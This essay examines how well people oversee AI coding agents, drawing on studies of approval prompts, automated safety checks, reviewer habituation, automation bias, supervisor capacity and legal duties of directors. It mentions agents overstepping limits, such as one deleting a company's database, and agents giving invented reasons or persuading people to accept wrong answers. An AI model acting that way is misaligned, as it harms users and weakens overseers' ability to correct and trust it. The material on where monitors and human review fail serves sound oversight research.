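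For the billing program, an account the manager can check might list five customers, with the invoices, payments and returns that led to each one's reminder. The head of billing could compare these with her ledger in a few minutes. Three paragraphs on how carefully the agent designed its matching procedure would take her as long to read and give her nothing to check.

### What interpretability research can tell a manager

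If an agent's words are an unreliable guide to what caused its behaviour, one could look inside the model instead. Interpretability researchers measure activity in parts of a model, work out what it represents, and change it to see whether the output changes. These methods are the closest anyone has come to mechanistic understanding, and Lindsey and colleagues used them to find that Claude's account of its arithmetic was wrong.

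Working out a model's reasoning from its internal activity is slow and uncertain, even for specialists. Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were short. In 2026, Li and colleagues used seven kinds of analysis on models anyone can download to look for a compact mechanism behind the models' tendency to follow an authority's hint, but found none. In their security study, they could detect from a model's internal activity whether its reasoning had covered particular steps, but software that analysed only the text did about as well. Suppressing one pattern of activity changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for randomly chosen patterns. Researchers can build on that result, but it doesn't help a manager who has to decide the same day whether to switch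 on a program.

The head of billing may get an alarm first. Developers have begun to use simple probes in some of their products. These are small programs that read a model's internal activity and flag particular patterns. Suppose a probe catches 90 percent of an agent's harmful steps and wrongly flags 1 percent of its harmless ones. If one step in a thousand is harmful, then out of 100,000 steps the probe correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 999. Only about one alarm in twelve is real, so someone who understands the agent's steps has to check every alarm, and the head of billing can't do that.

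Such a probe would probably not help with her actual problem either. It can flag a pattern that somebody has already learned to recognise, such as the activity that tends to accompany deception, but an agent that never considered credit notes might show no unusual activity.

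## Whether people catch agents' mistakes in practice

Answering an approval prompt should be easier than following a chain of thought, because a manager only has to notice when a command is dangerous and refuse it. She can do this without knowing why the agent wants to run it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how often people refused dangerous commands in a large test.

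### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each of the agent's actions in place of the user.

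The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and the automated check blocked 937 (89 percent). The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed flat.

Using the testers and the check together would hardly have helped. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

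The artificial setting could have raised or lowered the testers' rate. They had nothing of their own at risk, and being paid for a session gave them a reason to finish it quickly. But they knew that someone was watching, which should have made them more careful than a developer working alone. The 13.6 percent is therefore a rough guide at best to how well people protect their own work. The fall over a session is harder to attribute to the setting, which was equally artificial at the start. But part of the fall may occur because people who click quickly see more prompts, and so are overrepresented among those who reach 50.

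Anthropic also had a product to promote, since it published the figures when announcing that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans. The announcement omits how many harmless commands the testers or the check stopped, and a check that blocked everything would score 100 percent. Anthropic also reports that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

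These doubts are more about the size of the gap than its direction. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that it still lets through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He would rather run agents without access to anything they could damage.

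The 40 percent detection rate assumed for the head of billing looks high compared with these figures. If she noticed 13.6 percent of serious errors and still sent back 5 percent of sound programs, her check would be worth about $61 per program instead of $270. If she noticed only 5 percent of serious errors, her check would cost the firm $7.50 more per program than it saved, although someone that inattentive would probably send back fewer sound programs too.

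### Single steps and whole plans

People seem to pay more attention when an agent shows them a plan than when it asks them to approve a single action. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 percent of prompts for single actions but reject 39 percent of plans. About 62 percent of users have at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer).

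Perhaps people are better at overseeing an agent's aims than its steps, and developers' own accounts fit that idea. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. Sixty-five percent said they did so because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51 percent because it had changed more than they had requested, while only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command. The head of billing would probably do the same, since she could reject a plan that defined late customers wrongly but had no grounds for refusing a database connection.

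Approval rates alone can't establish whether people catch agents' mistakes, because they don't measure how often the user was right. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect overseer approves 99.9 percent of them, and someone who approves 97 percent refuses 30 commands for every dangerous one. Similarly, rejecting 39 percent of plans is poor oversight if 60 percent of them are faulty. Researchers had to plant dangerous commands to show that people were missing them.

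The gap has other possible explanations too. A plan contains many choices, and a user may reject a safe plan because she wanted a different layout. Developers may see dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, but far fewer plans. People who ask an agent to draw up a plan first presumably intend to read it. Plans are also more informative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give the most information, while most prompts in commercial products show only a one-line command.

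Two experiments suggest that having people oversee an agent's aims instead of its individual actions is not enough by itself. In the first, Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions, and compared approving each action, leaving approval to an AI model, and writing rules in advance about which consequences to allow. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rules stopped less overreach than either of the other methods, and that people had explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred.

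The other evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies of 12 people each with an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. When people accepted wrong answers, they often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

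A fairer comparison would plant faults in plans, as Anthropic did with commands, and count how many people notice them. Without that test, the 39 percent figure is encouraging evidence that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show that they engage with the right parts.

### What changes with experience

Over months of use, people more often let agents work without manual approval, but they also interrupt them more often. According to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, the share of Claude Code sessions that run without any manual approval rises from about 20 percent among new users to over 40 percent by a user's 750th session. The share of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) that users interrupt rises from about 5 to about 9 percent.

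Anthropic sees this mainly as a sign of growing skill. New users check each step before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work while they watch, and step in when something looks wrong. Good managers make the same change as they get to know their staff.

The less flattering interpretation is that people get used to clicking "yes" and stop reading. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often, although they give the agent far more freedom. The rise in interruptions could even hide a decline in vigilance. If experienced users set tasks that make each turn take twice as long, 9 interruptions per 100 turns are slightly fewer per hour of work than 5 per 100 were before. Many interruptions are also unrelated to mistakes. About a third supplied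 a correction or missing technical context, but 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user had already received enough help.

Code reviewers show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' contributions to public software projects in 2025. The reviewers approved 28 percent of contributions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42 percent in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of human contributions to the same projects declined over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

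Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, arguing that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but inspect just as closely. This argument is doubtful, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on, and the agents' developers released updates that year that may have improved the code. Telling justified trust from habituation would require knowing how many faults the reviewers let through, which Yu and colleagues did not measure.

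Both readings are probably true of different kinds of oversight. People who work with an agent for months may well learn when to interrupt it. But nothing they could learn over 50 prompts would justify approving dangerous commands more often, so the fall in Anthropic's experiment looks like complacency or fatigue.

### How experienced developers oversee agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 about how they oversee agents. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, nearly all used agents several times a week, and 12 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The researchers sorted the developers' oversight work into four forms.

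*Control in advance* means setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another called his file of instructions "the most important asset" and constantly revised it. Others did not change the agent's settings.

*Planning together* means drafting a plan with the agent, questioning it, and dividing the job into pieces small enough to test separately. When the agent kept misunderstanding the task, one developer wrote the central code himself and gave it to the agent as a guide. Another had learned from experience not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it made inconsistent decisions in different parts of a project.

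Developers rarely watched the agent work. They glanced at its notes, or became suspicious when it took unusually long. If they did catch a mistake halfway, some found it easier to stop the agent and start again than to correct it.

*Reviewing the result* took up most of the interviews. One developer read and approved every line of code that colleagues would depend on. Another, building a prototype just for a demonstration, was happy to let the agent "run wild". Developers found reviewing hard because they had not written the code. They also had to review it again whenever the agent fixed something, since the agent might have changed other parts too.

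The developers used four shortcuts to get through all this. They treated the plan as a record of what the agent had done. They accepted passed tests as proof that the code was right. They skimmed summaries, lists of functions and the agent's stated reasons, looking for anything odd. They also trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

Evidence suggests that each of these shortcuts can miss mistakes. Agents sometimes depart from the agreed plan, and METR's reviewers found that code can pass its tests and still be unfit to use. Skimming an agent's reasons is risky because the agent can invent them. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but different models often make the same mistakes.

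People who trust an agent with unfamiliar work check it least where they are least able to judge it. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," he said, adding that he had read every line and they "looked legit". He had paid attention, but he had no way of recognising a subtle mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues think developers take these shortcuts out of necessity rather than laziness. In their view, agents are too fast and too complex for users to follow everything they do, so developers have to settle for good-enough oversight. That level of oversight is reasonable for a prototype, but interviews cannot show how many errors the shortcuts let through. These developers also mostly gave agents small tasks, so the results may be worse for the long jobs that agents do now.

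### When experts defer to a machine

Long before there were AI agents, psychologists studied this kind of deference as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. They were about 80 percent accurate when the suggestions were right, but only 20 to 45 percent accurate when the suggestions were wrong. The effect was smaller among more experienced radiologists but did not disappear. In a 2022 experiment, recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

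People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice, so the net effect of the two mistakes matters. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

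When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. One of the experiments shows both effects. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine, while people who are bad at it overrule it at the wrong times.

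Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update that covers only generative AI, the kind that writes text and code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers and found the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better, people alone or AI alone. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and people did only small audits, so individual entries may be wrong. A large error is less likely because the results agree with the earlier analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

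Going by these averages, a manager who knows less about a task than her agent does will probably make its code worse if she corrects it line by line. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though that is only a correlation. Dividing the billing program this way, she would decide who counts as late and leave the code to the agent. We can't learn much about rare disasters from these averages. An overseer who slightly lowers everyday accuracy may still be worth having if she stops a command that would delete the database.

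### Not knowing and not looking

The remedy for a missed error depends on whether the overseer could not have recognised it or was not paying attention. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, came closest to separating these causes. They asked 36 people who knew some Python programming to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the built-in checks did not detect. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

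Participants fixed 28 of these 71 silent faults (one result was unusable). When they missed one, they usually felt sure of their work, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Where the attempt ended | Missed faults |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
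| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Got a result that exposed the fault, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

People did no checking of their own only in the six attempts in the first row. In the 14 attempts in the last three rows, people tried but fell short, mostly because they lacked understanding. The 23 in between are harder to classify, because someone who reruns the supplied example may not know what else to test or may not care to think about it.

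More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and even advanced programmers only 57 percent, though just six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so knowledge of the work mattered more than familiarity with the agents.

One task closely resembled the head of billing's: the program had to add up a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Participants fixed that fault 75 percent of the time, the highest rate for any task. An approved charge and an equal refund should leave a balance of zero, so anyone who thinks to try that will see the error. The head of billing could run this test without reading any code.

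Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also suggests that knowing the subject can matter more than knowing how to program. An AI model rated how well each user understood the task in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An accountant who has never used Python would count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules the program must enforce. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passed tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. People in software jobs succeeded only slightly more often than people in other jobs, at 30 percent against 26 percent. These figures measure how often people get work done with an agent. They don't measure how often people catch its hidden faults, because the billing program, with its 61 passed tests, could easily have counted as a success.

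Other findings involve people who knew enough to catch mistakes but did not use that knowledge. Anthropic's testers were professionals looking at clearly dangerous commands, and they can't have forgotten during a session what such commands do. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 percent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some kinds of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the other developers, a difference too small to mean much. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70 percent compared with 43 percent), perhaps because heavy users hear of more incidents and click through more prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 people clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts.

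The machine's answer influenced the radiologists' conclusions even though they knew how to read a mammogram and were looking at one.

Some approval prompts don't give users enough information to catch a mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions. Even an expert who reads the prompt carefully can't tell from it what the file will do.

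The programmers' results partly support the view that oversight requires understanding. People who knew the work caught more faults, although they were helped by understanding the domain, not the agent's reasons. The same results weaken the case for outcome control, because people who judged finished work missed most of the silent faults and still felt confident. The testers' results favour automated checks, at least for single commands, because the testers already had the knowledge that more training would give them but lacked a reason to keep reading.

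A firm can cut the number of permission prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do little harm. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Anthropic says this reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent. Feedback may also help. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had done, the share of silent faults the participants fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent, though practice may explain some of the increase.

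A visible failure also seems to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after a task in which the built-in checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true drop may be smaller. A firm that plants obvious faults to keep its reviewers alert will still probably have to do it often.

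## How many agents one person can oversee, and what happens to the overseer's skill

Even a reviewer who never lost concentration would run out of time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. In the company's research teams the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. The count includes only agents that employees started and any helpers those agents started, and it assumes each employee works 40 hours a week.

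The agents spent about 80 percent of session time waiting for a person to reply. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) titled a *Fortune* report with an employee's complaint about this, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. The share of sessions that employees devoted to managing agents, instead of to the work itself, rose from 10 to 22 percent. Wilmers and colleagues call this managing "meta-work", which includes planning for agents, reviewing them and building displays to monitor them.

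A waiting agent is not necessarily a problem. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs the firm little, and it may cost much more if a manager rushes her checks to keep the agent working.

### A week's reading

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week. They counted the tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time), allowed 0.75 words per token, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for four groups of staff:

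| Staff | Hours to read a week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

For engineers and researchers, 424 hours comes to about 6.4 million words per person. Someone who read for 40 hours would get through 9 percent of that, and someone who read for all 168 hours of the week would get through 40 percent.

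These figures probably understate the time a proper check would take, because 250 words a minute is a reading speed for ordinary prose, and nobody can check code that fast. However, no manager reads everything her staff write, and much of what an agent writes is of no lasting interest. By this calculation, engineers, at least, cannot oversee agents by reading everything they write, but they can still read samples or the parts that matter most.

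The quality of Anthropic's code does not seem to have declined so far. Wilmers and colleagues compared each person's agent-written code with code that person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the company's software. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that people deleted or reversed the two kinds equally often. But this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed, and Anthropic has not released the underlying data.

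### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study robots began asking how many machines one person can supervise more than twenty years ago. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time. This is how long a person can ignore the robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long each intervention takes. Together they give the fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate at once:

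*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Suppose a manager can leave each of her agents alone for 60 minutes, and each intervention takes her 6 minutes. While the first agent works, she has time to see 10 others, so she can run 11. If she instead needs 20 minutes per intervention to understand an agent's work properly, she has time for only 3 others and can run 4.

According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the experiments in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* showed that people directing simulated robots on a search task gained little from having more than about eight. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work that put the limit between eight and twelve. The number depends heavily on the task, and it rises if one command can direct many robots. A manager can likewise give twenty agents the same instruction, though they may then all make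 the same mistake.

The formula can be used with any interaction time, even one too short for a useful check. Suppose the head of billing oversees agents that each take an hour to write a program. She notices 40 percent of serious errors if she spends 20 minutes on each program, but only 10 percent if she spends 6. She gets through three programs an hour with four agents and ten with 11. Suppose also that one program in twenty has an error that costs $20,000, and that she again acts in time on 80 percent of the errors she notices. With four agents, the expected harm from errors she doesn't stop is $680 per program, or $2,040 an hour. With 11, it is $920 per program, or $9,200 an hour. Running 11 agents is the better choice only if each program is worth more than about $1,020 to the firm before counting that harm.

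Her director, however, will see the number of programs long before he sees the harm.

### Queues and lost threads

The formula also assumes that the agents are alike, work independently, and never need help at the same moment, but real requests bunch together. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning simple tasks would take up 8.5 to 31 percent of one operator's time on average, depending on the task, but warns that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long the robots may wait for help.

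Suppose the 60 and 6 minutes are only averages, and both times vary at random (exponentially, in the standard queueing model). With 11 agents, each request waits about 13 minutes on average before the manager starts on it, and she is busy 84 percent of the time. With six agents, the wait drops to about 4 minutes, and she is free nearly half the time. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in simulations that people supervising robots may do better below their full capacity.

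Each time she returns to an agent, she also has to work out what it was doing. If that adds 5 minutes to the 6, the formula gives 6 agents instead of 11. The drone pilots in *FleetScape* (2026) needed about 5 seconds to reorient themselves before they took manual control of a drone. A manager who comes back to an hour of an agent's programming will need much longer.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting times to a simulation of one person supervising several drones. The number of drones a person could control fell by up to 67 percent, mainly because drones waited while the operator had lost track of the situation. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator handled only exceptions, the number still fell by 36 percent. If the same reductions applied to AI agents, a person who could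 otherwise oversee 11 agents could oversee seven at best and three or four at worst.

Agents that can't tell which requests are urgent make the queue worse. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a cut finger. Some employees have set up an agent to sort the other agents' requests, which saves time as long as it sorts them correctly.

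Neglect time is the hardest number for a manager to estimate, since it can be far shorter than the time an agent can run. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in nine seconds. With that neglect time and six-minute interventions, the fan-out is 1.025, so the agent's user could not safely have run a second agent, or even looked away from the first. A login key that did not allow deletion would have raised the neglect time far more than closer attention could have. The number of agents a manager can oversee therefore depends as much on the limits her firm sets as on her ability.

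### Ironies of automation

Supervising a machine may weaken the overseer's ability, as Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise her argument that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline. The operator is then least prepared to step in when it matters most.

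Someone who controls a boiler by hand, for example, might adjust it forty times a day. Once a computer controls it, she takes over perhaps four times a year, always when something has gone wrong. She is out of practice, and the cases she still gets are the hardest ones. She also hasn't followed the boiler's drift away from normal over the previous hour. Regular practice can preserve her skill, but she needs good records or a good display to learn what happened in that hour.

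The head of billing cannot program, so she relies entirely on her knowledge of billing to catch the agent's mistakes, and she risks losing that knowledge. She knows about credit notes because she and her staff have spent years on the phone with customers who returned goods. If the agent sends the reminders for the next three years, they will have far fewer of those conversations.

### What is known about skill loss

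Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", which goes further than saying that oversight is difficult. To support this claim, a study has to show that people become worse at the work after using AI, including when they work without it. Much of the research they cite shows instead that people check less carefully while a machine is helping them. This carelessness lets errors through, but it might disappear as soon as people work without the machine.

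Of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite for deskilling, a 2025 colonoscopy study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* comes closest to showing it. The study followed doctors at several centres after they had been exposed to AI, but it was observational, so something else that changed over the same period could explain the result. Mitchell and colleagues also cite initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions. This is much weaker support, because those people may have been doing less of the writing.

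Poor oversight could also affect how agents are trained. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approval could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later oversight worse. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and have not measured it, but it fits the experiment in which models trained on human approval became better at getting people to accept wrong answers.

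Some of Anthropic's staff worry about losing their skills. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One explained that engineers who debug a hard problem by hand read a lot of unrelated code, which teaches them how the whole system works, but they don't learn this when Claude goes straight to the fault. Another worried less about their own skills than about losing the ability to "safely use AI for the tasks that I care about".

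A security engineer said Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and that only someone with experience would have recognised the danger.

Others were unconcerned. One said they had lost skill as a software engineer but could regain it if necessary, and another said they had lost only minor skills, such as making charts. These accounts do not measure skill, and the survey was not anonymous. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, so they may have had stronger opinions than their colleagues. The survey also dates from August 2025, when more than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Within a year, agents were working six times as many hours as the staff.

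### Keeping the overseer sharp

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies, some for agent developers and some for the firms that use agents. Several deliberately slow the overseer down. She might have to record her own answer before she sees the agent's, or state the assumption behind her approval. The head of billing could mark ten customers on her ledger as late or not late before she opens the agent's list of customers to chase for payment. If the list includes a customer she marked as not late, either she or the agent is wrong, and she can find out which without reading any code.

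Firms can also require breaks, split long jobs into shifts, and rotate people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. They can have staff regularly do the underlying work by hand. Some Anthropic engineers already choose to do this occasionally with problems they know Claude could solve. A firm can also separate roles so that the person who approves an agent's work doesn't benefit from approving it. Under that rule, the head of billing couldn't approve the program she has promised her director by Friday.

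The evidence is best for deliberate friction, which means making people think before they accept an AI's advice. A 2021 experiment that Mitchell and colleagues cite found that this can reduce overreliance, although people tend to like such systems less. The effect may not carry over to someone who answers agents' requests all day, because approving an occasional recommendation is different work. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they saw. Friction is therefore more likely to help if the firm saves it for a few important decisions.

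There is less evidence for the other remedies. Mitchell and colleagues drew most of the list from research on other kinds of automation and added a few ideas of their own, but they did not test the remedies on people who oversee agents. Practising a skill without AI presumably preserves it, but we don't know how much practice is enough or whether it makes people better at catching an agent's mistakes.

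A firm could test whether practice helps staff oversee an agent by planting known faults in the agent's work and comparing staff who practise with staff who don't. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted faults for another purpose, to detect when someone needs a break or retraining. They acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. If a firm tracks how long reviewers spend on each approval, some will leave the window open while they do something else.

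The remedies also take time, which lowers the number of agents a person can oversee. If recording her own answer first adds 2 minutes to each 6-minute intervention, the manager who could run 11 agents can run 8. Working by hand for half a day a week takes another tenth of her time. A firm that bought agents to save labour may not want to give up that time, especially since the benefit is avoided errors, which are hard to see.

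### Moving up a level

Many people think overseers won't miss the skills they lose. Early programmers wrote instructions for particular machines and managed the computer's memory by hand. Later languages did this for them, and most programmers stopped learning how. One Anthropic employee was glad to have learned such low-level operations but would now "rather care about what the code allows me to do". Managers promoted out of a craft also leave the detailed work to others. An architect who runs a large practice may not have drawn a staircase in ten years, but she can still choose the right projects and tell when a drawing is wrong.

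The way people already use agents gives this view some support. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed for its study of expertise, people mostly decided what to do and Claude mostly decided how to do it. Hiring managers at Anthropic now put more weight on judgement and autonomy, and less on technical expertise. If people's contribution is judgement about aims, a manager who no longer writes code has more time to exercise it.

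The comparison with programming languages depends on the level below being reliable. A compiler, the program that translates a modern language into machine instructions, does the same thing every time, and specialists maintain it. Programmers can forget about memory because it rarely goes wrong without their noticing. An agent may do a job differently on each run and can misunderstand what its user wants. Mitchell and colleagues make a related point about search engines, which people also adapted to. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and its user has to keep track of a plan as the agent carries it out.

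The comparison with promoted managers assumes that they learned the craft first. The architect can spot a bad staircase because she once drew hundreds of them, and doctors who run hospitals can judge medical work because they once did it. One senior engineer at Anthropic knows what an answer should look like from years of programming "the hard way", and said that someone earlier in their career would have to work deliberately to keep learning instead of accepting whatever the model produced.

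Fewer people may get those years. At Anthropic, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent, and the junior share of technical staff fell from 21 percent in early 2025 to 14 percent. Hochstein finds this unsurprising and depressing, because all senior engineers begin as junior ones. A company can hire people who learned their trade elsewhere, but only if other companies keep training them.

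The view that people can move up to supervising agents is therefore most convincing where the agent's errors are rare or easy to see, and for people who already know the work. It is much less convincing for their successors. If the next head of billing has only ever supervised the agent, she may not know to ask how it treats a customer who returned his goods. Her firm could have her chase late payments by phone for her first six months, although by then the agent would be doing that job faster.

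## Who answers for an agent that nobody understood

Suppose the head of billing switches the agent on, and it demands payment from a customer for goods he has already returned. The customer will want somebody to answer for the mistake, but the agent has no money or job to lose, and the head of billing never understood its code. Courts have long had to decide how much people must understand before they can answer for work that others did, often in cases about company directors.

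### Directors who did not understand the accounts

In September 2007 the directors of Centro, an Australian shopping-centre group, approved its yearly accounts. One set listed about $1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out some US$1.75 billion of guarantees. Another misclassified a further $500 million. *For Directors, A Wake-Up Call from Down Under* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011) points out that the outside auditors and the group's own staff also missed these errors.

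In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), the regulator sued all seven directors in the Federal Court of Australia and won. The judge called them intelligent, experienced and conscientious, and nobody had suggested that they were dishonest. They could leave the book-keeping to others, but each of them had to read and understand the accounts before approving them, and to keep "a questioning mind".

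The Centro directors argued that the facts about the borrowings were lost in a very large pack of board papers. *What does the Centro case mean for directors?*, by the law firm Clayton Utz, quotes the judge's answer: "A board can control the information it receives." He added that volume and complexity might excuse misreading a less important document, but not misreading financial statements.

The directors lacked, or failed to use, only modest knowledge. They had to know that a current liability is generally one the company must pay within 12 months, and to compare the accounts with debts they already knew about or should have known about. The head of billing is in much the same position with credit notes. If she approves the program without comparing its list of customers with her ledger, the judge's reasoning counts against her. It counts much less against her if she misses a flaw in the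 code, because he relied on the fact that these directors could have spotted the errors "without difficulty".

That is only an analogy, because the duty belongs to directors and she is an employee. The penalty was also light, as the court later decided that the embarrassment of the judgment was punishment enough for the non-executive directors.

### Relying on others in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors may rely more heavily on other people. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, reports from its officers and employees, or outside experts. The directors must reasonably believe that the matter is within an expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate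 Law* (2018) calls good faith the most important and trickiest of these requirements.

An AI agent does not fit this list well, because the provision covers reports from a "person" and an agent is not legally a person. A director who relied on an agent's analysis might have to argue that the analysis was part of the company's records. If the finance chief presented the same analysis as her own report, the director would probably be protected. The rule therefore gives boards a reason to have a human vouch for an agent's work, but it does not ensure that the human understands it.

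Directors of Delaware corporations must make sure that bad news can reach them. The duty comes from the Delaware Court of Chancery's decision in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). McLaughlin and McGovern (2020) quote its requirement that directors try in good faith to ensure that "information and reporting systems exist". These systems should give managers and the board accurate information early enough to judge whether the company is obeying the law and how well it is doing.

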